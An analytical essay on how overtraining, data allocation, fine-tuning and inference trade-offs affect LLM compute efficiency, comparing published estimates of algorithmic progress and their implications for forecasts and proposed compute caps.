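Patel and Han, who published the September 2026 comparison of corpora and recipes through the Dwarkesh Podcast, wrote that frontier models are "up to 100x overtrained" relative to Chinchilla. They said overtraining saves inference compute in reinforcement learning and deployment, but they named no model and gave no calculation.

Disclosed token counts support the figure for small models. Llama 3 8B was trained at 94 times the Chinchilla ratio, Google's Gemma 2 9B at 44, Gemma 7B at 43 and Llama 2 7B at 14. (An appendix by Roberts and colleagues gives multiples of about 889, 857 and 290 for the last three, but those are tokens per parameter and so 20 times too high.) The multiples for large models with disclosed counts are much lower. Llama 3.1 405B was trained at about twice the ratio, and DeepSeek-V3 at 20 times even when counting only active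 parameters.

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b may well have been trained at more than 100 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters, counting only active parameters. It has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) uses an Epoch AI estimate of 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP for its training. At 100 times the Chinchilla ratio, the model would have trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which would take only 6 per cent of that compute. It therefore exceeded 100 times the ratio unless nearly all the remaining compute went to post-training. It cannot have reached 100 times the ratio for its total parameters, because pretraining would have needed more compute than the whole estimate. The optimal ratio per active parameter is also higher for a mixture-of-experts model than for a dense one,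 so a comparison with the dense ratio overstates how far gpt-oss-120b is from its own optimum.

The supply of text makes it hard for the very largest runs to reach 100 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. With Grok 4's compute budget, a dense model at that ratio would have about 200 billion parameters and train on 410 trillion tokens, or 41 passes over a stock of 10 trillion. With 10^25 FLOP, it would have 29 billion parameters and train on 58 trillion tokens, which is much more feasible.

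Ruiloba Portilla's trend gives the claim some indirect support. Model size relative to the Chinchilla optimum for the same compute has fallen by 42% a year. With compute fixed, halving a model's size doubles its training tokens, so this decline nearly triples the ratio of tokens to parameters each year. At that rate, a model at the optimum in early 2022 would have successors with 100 times as many tokens per parameter by mid-2026. But the trend includes small models as well as large ones. It also counts only active parameters, so part of the decline reflects the spread of mixture-of-experts designs.

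The claim makes economic sense if a model is used heavily enough. By the lifetime condition, a ratio 100 times the rule is best when inference and reinforcement learning together use a little over four times as much compute as pretraining. Transformer cited one estimate that 44 per cent of OpenAI's compute went to inference. If pretraining took a tenth of the company's compute, inference would use 4.4 times as much as pretraining, which is about the proportion required. The claim is therefore plausible for some widely used models, but nobody outside the leading companies can confirm it for their flagship models.

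### Does overtraining make fine-tuning harder?

An overtrained model might predict text better but make a worse product. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers, and this can damage what it learned earlier. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in pretraining. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning but worse afterwards, by up to 3 per cent on a test of following instructions and 2 per cent on science questions. After fine-tuning, it performed about as well as a version with half as much pretraining.

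They attribute this to models becoming more sensitive to parameter changes as pretraining continues. When they added random noise of a fixed strength to the parameters of small models, longer pretraining led to more damage, which eventually outweighed the benefit of the extra text. The same happened with fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

The harm appeared in OLMo-1B beyond 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 2,500 per parameter, but not in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. Llama 3 8B lies between those ratios. It is unclear whether the threshold depends on the ratio, the total number of tokens or the training method, so these results cannot show whether Meta trained Llama 3 8B on too many tokens.

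Two later studies attribute much of the problem to the usual lowering of the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) found that models became more sensitive to later changes as the rate fell. In SmolLM3-3B, whose developers kept the rate constant until the final phase, forgetting rose suddenly when the rate fell. Fine-tuning with smaller steps reduced the damage. Most of their models had 1 to 3 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that the link between the falling rate and sensitivity is a correlation. The falling rate also cannot be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all their controlled runs and still found more sensitivity after longer training.

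Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested keeping the learning rate constant to the end of pretraining. Their 8-billion-parameter model finished pretraining with a loss 0.127 nats higher than the best conventional schedule produced, but after fine-tuning it scored 1.1 points higher than the best model trained on any other schedule. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the advantage was 0.3 points. They report that the advantage also holds for overtrained models.

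Harder fine-tuning therefore looks like a drawback that developers can reduce, not a fixed limit on overtraining. Roberts and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered the optimal amount of overtraining under their law but left it well above the Chinchilla ratio. The experiment by Yano and colleagues is a bigger problem for measuring efficiency by pretraining loss. A difference of 0.127 nats is most of Chinchilla's reducible loss under the refitted constants, so by the formula the constant learning rate would be a huge waste of compute, even though it produced the better final model.

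### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

Overtraining uses more compute in training to reduce the compute needed for inference. A developer can also do the reverse by training with less compute and letting the model reason for longer or make more attempts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites studies in which small models that generated more tokens beat larger ones at the same inference budget.

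Ruiloba Portilla estimated the trade-off between training and inference compute from published results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Leading models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70 per cent, while those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. (The post puts the increase at 1.4 orders of magnitude, but its token counts give 1.2.) Villalobos and Atkinson had earlier estimated that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude requires one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute.

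A smaller model uses less compute per token, so inference compute rises by less than the number of tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with a tenth of the compute is about 3.2 times smaller, so generating 14 times as many tokens takes only 4.6 times as much inference compute. A developer who cut a training run from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP would then use less compute in total if the larger model would have used less than about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for inference over its life. With heavier use, the larger training run would take less compute overall.

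Training compute can be exchanged for inference compute only within limits. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores stopped improving beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute did better at every inference budget. The gain from additional tokens also varies by task. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models gained about five times as much per additional token as the smaller one on SciCode, a scientific programming test, but the smaller one gained more on a test of using tools in conversation. The estimates compare models from different companies and dates, and their training compute is often uncertain, so 14 is a rough figure for one benchmark, not a general rate.

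### What the rule measures under another objective

The Chinchilla formula with refitted constants implies that a compute-optimal model could have reached Llama 3 8B's loss with 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute. By this estimate, the other 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP used to train Llama 3 8B went toward making the model smaller. Whether that extra compute was worthwhile depends on how many people use the model and what hardware it runs on, which the formula does not account for.

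Whether a training run looks wasteful therefore depends on whether one counts only training compute or all the compute a model uses over its lifetime. Llama 3 8B used 5.5 times as much training compute as necessary. Its lifetime compute would be 1.8 times that of the most efficient model of equal quality after serving 10 trillion tokens, but only about 2 per cent higher after 100 trillion. An analyst who knows only the training budget cannot tell whether the extra training was wasteful.

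## How the choice of benchmark changes the measured sources of progress

Estimates of total progress in AI depend on the choice of benchmark, as the verdict on Llama 3 8B does. Researchers choose a performance measure, an older method to compare with and a training budget, and each choice changes how much of the progress they attribute to data allocation.

### Effective parameters and effective data

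Ho and colleagues wanted to know how much language models had improved through better methods, as opposed to larger training runs. They started from the Chinchilla loss formula and multiplied parameters and tokens by factors that grow with the calendar year Y:

N_eff = N·e^(α′(Y−Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(β′(Y−Y₀))

N_eff is the number of effective parameters, D_eff is the number of effective tokens, and Y₀ is a reference year. If a 2020 model has a lower loss than a 2016 model with the same number of parameters N and tokens D, the formula can fit both losses only if effective parameters or effective data grew between those years. Since compute is proportional to N times D, the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Ho and colleagues left the irreducible loss out of most versions of the formula because they could not estimate it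 from their data.

In their preferred fit, Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. They warn that they did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold efficiency gain anywhere in their data.

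The method cannot separate better data from better use of data, because its formula has no term for the quality of the corpus. Suppose one team removes spam from its corpus, so that the model learns twice as much from each token, and another team gets the same benefit from a better optimiser. Both teams need half as many tokens as before, so both double D_eff.

Even the split between parameters and data is uncertain. The central estimates imply that effective data doubled every nine months and effective parameters only every 12 years, but neither growth rate differs significantly from zero. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to random resamples of their models, a higher estimate for one came with a lower estimate for the other, and only their sum was reasonably stable.

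Rebalancing, the move from the Kaplan allocation to the Chinchilla rule, should contribute almost nothing to the 22,000 figure. A developer who adopts the Chinchilla rule trains a smaller model on more tokens, and the formula already includes both parameters (N) and tokens (D). If its exponents are right, it predicts the lower loss from N and D alone, leaving none of the improvement to the time trend. But the fitted exponents are 0.068 for parameters and 0.040 for data, while controlled experiments put both near 0.35. With exponents that far off, some of the benefit may have ended up in the time trend.

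### Selection bias

The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. In reality some are ahead of others, and they probably decide how large a run to train after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can distort the estimate. In a simplified version with data alone, the true relationship is

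ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

where ε is how far a developer's methods are ahead of the average for the year. Nobody observes ε, and the rate of progress is β_year/β.

If developers with better methods also train on more text, an analyst will attribute part of their advantage to the text, so the estimate of β will be too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. The opposite happens if developers with better methods use less text because they can lead the market without it. In Whitfill's simulations with true progress of 45 per cent a year, the estimate was 16.5 per cent when ε and the amount of data had a correlation of 0.5, and 93 per cent when the correlation was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on the assumed variation in methods between developers.

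Whitfill suspects that Ho and colleagues' estimate of the rate of progress is too high. Experiments give a β of about 0.37, roughly nine times the 0.04 they found, so to a first approximation their rate is nine times too fast. Because the rate compounds, correcting it would reduce the nine-year gain from 22,000-fold to about threefold. A threefold gain is hard to believe, since Gundlach and colleagues directly measured a gain of a factor of 7.9 between a small LSTM and a small modern Transformer.

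Whitfill's own equations suggest that selection cannot explain the whole difference in β. Selection strong enough to lower β from 0.37 to 0.04 would also have inflated β_year. The fitted β_year is only 0.036, so if training sets grew by more than about 12 per cent a year, its true value would be negative, meaning that methods got worse over time. The training sets of leading models grew much faster than that. Whitfill says the two values of β could also differ for many other reasons. One, which Ho and colleagues point out, is that about 80 per cent of their models with known compute fall in a range where the Kaplan and Chinchilla curves have similar slopes.

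The direction of the bias remains unknown, and the interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months does not account for it. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers assign methods and compute themselves.

### Where a gain of 3,360 comes from

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments and calculated the total efficiency gain by combining the gains from separate changes. In the newest version of their paper, the total gain between 2012 and 2023 is 3,360-fold, evaluated at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Because the separate gains multiply, each one's share of the total is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total gain.

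| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer with Kaplan's allocation | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing from Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts designs and smaller improvements | 2.6 | 12% |

With the refitted Chinchilla constants, rebalancing saves a factor of 2.4 instead of 3.7, and its share of the logarithm of the total gain drops to about 11 per cent. The total itself need not change. Gundlach and colleagues trained early-style Transformers with a good allocation, not Kaplan's, and divided their gain over LSTMs by the calculated benefit of rebalancing. If that benefit is 2.4, the gain from the LSTM to the Kaplan-style Transformer rises from 352 to about 540, which leaves the product of the two unchanged. The choice of constants therefore affects how much of the gain is attributed to allocation and how much to architecture.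 If developers would otherwise have kept GPT-3's ratio of tokens to parameters, rebalancing saved only a factor of 1.6, and its share is about 6 per cent.

Other assumptions matter much more for the total. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated curves from models with at most 29 million parameters across about five orders of magnitude in compute. When they changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. That range includes Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000.

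The measured gain also depends on whether the budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is the Transformer's or the LSTM's. If it is the Transformer's, the published curves imply that an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much compute to match it, close to the product of 352 and 3.7. If it is the LSTM's, the curves imply a gain of only about 230. The paper's formal definition fixes the older method's budget, and the 3.7 for rebalancing follows that definition, but the larger figure seems to fix the newer method's budget. Using 230 would lower the total to about 600 and raise rebalancing's share to 20 per cent.

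Ho and colleagues had estimated the Transformer's gain at only 7.2-fold, about a fifth of their total gain on a log scale. Their formula only let the Transformer lower the loss by a fixed proportion, so it could not represent a steeper curve. The Transformer is therefore a fairly small item in their decomposition, although it is the largest in the other. Most of the difference comes from allowing the exponent to change.

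The gain from mixture-of-experts models is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues took a constant factor of 2 from the literature. Tillman, in Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms, cites two later estimates, a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. In both, the gain grows with compute. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the total gain to a factor of about 12,000 and cut the share due to rebalancing to 14 per cent.

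The two totals cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues treat the 22,000-fold gain as covering 2012 to 2023, which makes the totals differ by a factor of 6.5, but Ho and colleagues calculated it from 2014. An eight-month halving time over the full eleven years gives a gain of more than 90,000-fold, which widens the difference to a factor of nearly 28.

### The same models, measured against different ancestors

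Gundlach and colleagues show that the choice of reference algorithm can create or remove a trend. They consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, identical in design and trained with more compute each year. The models' efficiency gain grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant at 2 when measured against dense Transformers.

The gain relative to LSTMs grows entirely because training runs get larger on a steeper scaling curve. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so if the gain grows 63 per cent a year, it rises roughly as compute to the power 0.35.

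Rebalancing has the same effect. With the refitted constants, the compute saving relative to Kaplan's rule rises from 17-fold at 10^25 FLOP to 39-fold at 10^26. At the same growth in compute, a developer who followed the Chinchilla rule would appear to become 66 per cent more efficient each year when measured against Kaplan's rule, but would show almost no improvement against a developer who kept GPT-3's ratio.

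In many models of AI progress, efficiency gains still do not depend on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, models capability as a linear function of the logarithm of compute. It assumes that better methods shift the line without changing its slope, and leaves changes in slope to later work. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which studies whether models with small budgets can catch up with the frontier, also uses a constant multiplier. It argues that a steeper exponent would not change its results because this would be equivalent to multiplying another growth rate in the model by a constant.

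That works for a single change of exponent while budgets keep growing. If the gain rises as compute to the power 0.35, effective compute grows as actual compute to the power 1.35. But when compute stops growing, a constant annual improvement continues, while the gain from a steeper curve stops increasing.

### Four innovations under four benchmarks

The choice of constraint and objective can matter as much as the choice of ancestor. Consider four innovations:

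- Rebalancing raises the ratio from GPT-3's 1.7 tokens per parameter to about 20.
- Better repetition makes repeated text as useful as new text.
- Better filtering keeps the best tenth of a corpus, with each remaining token worth three average ones.
- Overtraining uses ten times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters.

The table gives the factor by which each one reduces the compute needed, so a number below 1 means it increases compute. The numbers come from Muennighoff and colleagues' constants and effective-data formula, without the disputed correction for surplus parameters. The column for limited text assumes a budget of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times Grok 4's, and 10 trillion unique tokens. For filtering, those 10 trillion are what remains of a stock of 100 trillion. The last column assumes unlimited text and a compute-optimal model that takes four times as much compute to run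 over its lifetime as to train.

| Innovation | Training compute, unlimited text | Training compute, limited text | Compute for a fixed downstream score | Lifetime compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing | 1.7 | 1.4 | Above 1, size unmeasured | 3.8 |
| Better repetition | 1 | 1.3 | Unmeasured, probably small at four passes | 1 |
| Better filtering | 3 | 2.8 | From below 1 to about 12 | 1.2 |
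| Overtraining | 0.6 | 0.4 | Below 1 | 1.6 |

Rebalancing looks best when measured by lifetime compute. GPT-3's ratio takes 1.7 times as much training compute to reach a given loss, and the resulting model is more than four times larger, so it takes more than four times as much compute to run.

When text is limited, rebalancing helps less because a smaller model needs more passes over the same tokens. At 5 × 10^28 FLOP, the Chinchilla ratio would require 40 passes, compared with 12 for GPT-3's ratio. Under the same formula, moving from 1.7 to 20 tokens per parameter would then reduce efficiency, with a gain factor of about 0.8. This comparison depends heavily on the disputed effect of surplus parameters. If the correction in the 2023 formula is right, most of the parameters in the very large models that GPT-3's ratio prescribes are wasted, and rebalancing at 5 × 10^27 FLOP gives a gain factor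 of nearly 5 instead of 1.4.

Any measurement with unlimited text will miss the value of better repetition completely, and would count strong weight decay as a step backwards.

Filtering saves a much smaller share of a model's lifetime compute than of its training compute, because better tokens shorten the training run for a model of a given size but don't reduce the compute needed to run it. When text is limited, filtering keeps most of its advantage in this example because the developer can train a larger model instead of making many more passes over the data. It may do worse in practice. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Tillman cites, claims that the benefit shrinks as compute grows and that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all.

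The measured gains from filtering vary most on downstream tests. Patel and Han found that reaching a given test score took 12 times less compute with the 2025 corpus than with the 2019 one. On a test that does not resemble the filtered text, filtering can increase the compute needed, as Li and colleagues' filter did on elementary science questions.

Overtraining is the only one of the four whose gain is below 1 under one objective and clearly above 1 under another. A model trained at ten times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters takes 58 per cent more compute to train than the compute-optimal model but is 40 per cent as large. Overtraining saves compute overall once running the compute-optimal model would take about as much compute as training it. Fine-tuning can damage an overtrained model and lower its downstream score, while repeated sampling favours small models.

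### Why rebalancing can happen only once

Rebalancing gives a one-time gain, because once a developer has adopted the best split for a given loss formula, budget and supply of text, no other split can lower the loss further. The gain from reallocating again is therefore a factor of exactly 1. The best split's advantage over Kaplan's rule still grows with every larger run, but a developer already using that split gains nothing more from rebalancing.

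Developers may not have found the exact optimum, but correcting small errors saves little compute, about 7 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B if the refitted constants are right.

Changing the allocation can yield larger gains only if the optimization problem changes, as it can when text becomes scarce relative to compute. With 5 × 10^27 FLOP and 10 trillion unique tokens, replacing the Chinchilla ratio with the best split for scarce text gives a gain of only 1.06×. With 5 × 10^28 FLOP and the same text, the gain is about 1.4×, and the best ratio is between 4 and 5 processed tokens per parameter. If compute budgets keep growing faster than the supply of text, developers can make new allocation gains for some years. These gains recover only part of what is lost to the shortage, since a run with unlimited fresh text would do better still.

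Changing the objective has a similar effect. Once developers counted inference, the compute-optimal allocation was no longer the best one, and they could save lifetime compute by overtraining. That gain is also one-time for any given level of use. A better corpus or architecture changes the loss formula, so developers have to find the best split between model size and data again. With a corpus worth 12 times as much per token, adjusting that split accounts for a factor of about 1.7 in the 12-fold gain. Whether to attribute that factor to allocation or to data is partly a matter of convention, because it would not exist without the new corpus.

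### What this means for forecasts

A forecaster who treats rebalancing as part of a steady trend will expect it to happen again. Gundlach and colleagues' total of 3,360 over eleven years is 2.1-fold a year, or 40-fold over the next five years. Excluding the factor of 3.7 for rebalancing lowers the five-year figure to 22-fold, or to 27-fold if the refitted factor of 2.4 is excluded instead. If the move from LSTMs to Transformers is also unrepeatable, only the factor of 2.6 remains, and five years of progress at that rate would bring a gain of about 1.5-fold. A forecaster could then add a factor of 8 for better data, based on Patel and Han's 12-fold gain over six years, if a trend measured at 10^19 FLOP holds for much larger runs.

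Forecasters have drawn different conclusions from this evidence. In a February 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 estimate, conceded that Whitfill's objection could be devastating. He still thought that the compute needed for a given capability was falling about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. His new estimate includes post-training, which the 2024 paper left out.

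Ho's own figure seemed to him too large to be explained by changes in algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so a tenfold annual gain implies a million-fold difference in efficiency between two fairly similar designs. He attributes the difference partly to scale-dependent gains and partly to better data, including text written by larger models. He thinks better data explains more easily than scale why capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

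His post relies on an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, in which the total at 10^23 FLOP was over 20,000. The newer results imply roughly 7,000 at that budget. The lower figure makes scale-dependent gains a weaker explanation for very fast progress, so data and post-training would have to account for more of it.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, is much more sceptical about how much the algorithms have improved. He calls the eight-month halving time "mostly a weird artifact" of the method. In his account, developers have always kept their training settings close to optimal, except for one mistake that they corrected in 2022 with the Chinchilla rule. He thinks that better learning algorithms, excluding the Transformer and that correction, have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year.

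Byrnes illustrates the artefact with a developer who switches to Transformers in 2018 and then only scales up, and he says Ho and colleagues' method would report continuing algorithmic progress. The method would not necessarily do so, because its formula includes model size (N) and training data (D) as well as the year. Models of equal size trained on equal data in 2019 and 2023 would therefore show no progress. The artefact could still occur because their preferred fit uses the same exponents for all architectures and larger runs came later. Ho and colleagues also tried exponents that change over time, and those versions predicted held-out models almost as well as the preferred fit.

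As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests at one six-hundredth of the training cost. He suggests that this 600-fold reduction breaks down into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient use of the hardware and 8 from better data. But he chose these factors to show that his account could fit, and he describes himself as far from an expert on the topic.

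Ho and Byrnes disagree less than it appears from their numbers, because they are measuring different things. Ho's tenfold rate covers everything that improves capabilities for a given amount of training compute, while Byrnes's 30 per cent covers only the learning algorithm and he lists data and reinforcement learning separately. He argues that better data mainly improves performance on tests and in applications, rather than how well a model predicts a fixed collection of text. Ho's 2024 estimate was based on predicting Wikipedia and newspaper text, so it may have missed much of the progress in data that his later estimate includes.

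They still disagree about how large the total is. Byrnes also doubts Anthropic head Dario Amodei's claim that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. He suspects that the figure counts some hardware improvements twice.

Tillman is less willing to extrapolate in either direction. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, he compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025, when budgets were growing, with a 155-fold gain for runs held at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months with growing budgets and every 13 months at fixed compute, where most of the gain comes from the Transformer. This suggests slow progress if compute stops growing. But Tillman also argues that each increase in compute may make new algorithms worth finding, so the past rate may be a poor guide to what researchers could discover at 10^32 FLOP.

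That uncertainty matters most for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research improve themselves rapidly without more hardware. Ho thinks scale dependence makes this less likely, because research alone could not deliver gains that need larger training runs. Tillman thinks it could make an explosion more or less likely, depending on how many undiscovered algorithms a given amount of compute makes available. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another reason for caution, since developers were scaling up and that may be why they found algorithms that favour large runs. With fixed compute, developers or an AI system might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do.

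One proposed treaty would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and also restrict research, because its proposers assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Tillman concludes that if much of that fall depends on larger runs, the cap would work better than they expect and there would be less need to restrict research. Letting runs grow while holding back algorithms would work worse, in Tillman's view, because larger runs make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice, even when researchers implement them badly.

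Both conclusions are weaker if progress comes mainly from data, because a better corpus could improve models below the cap. It is also unclear how data-driven progress would affect an intelligence explosion. Ho suggests that AI systems might drive an explosion by building better training tasks, without larger training runs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines the objection that new data would take too long to collect, and concludes that data shortages would slow an explosion but not prevent one.
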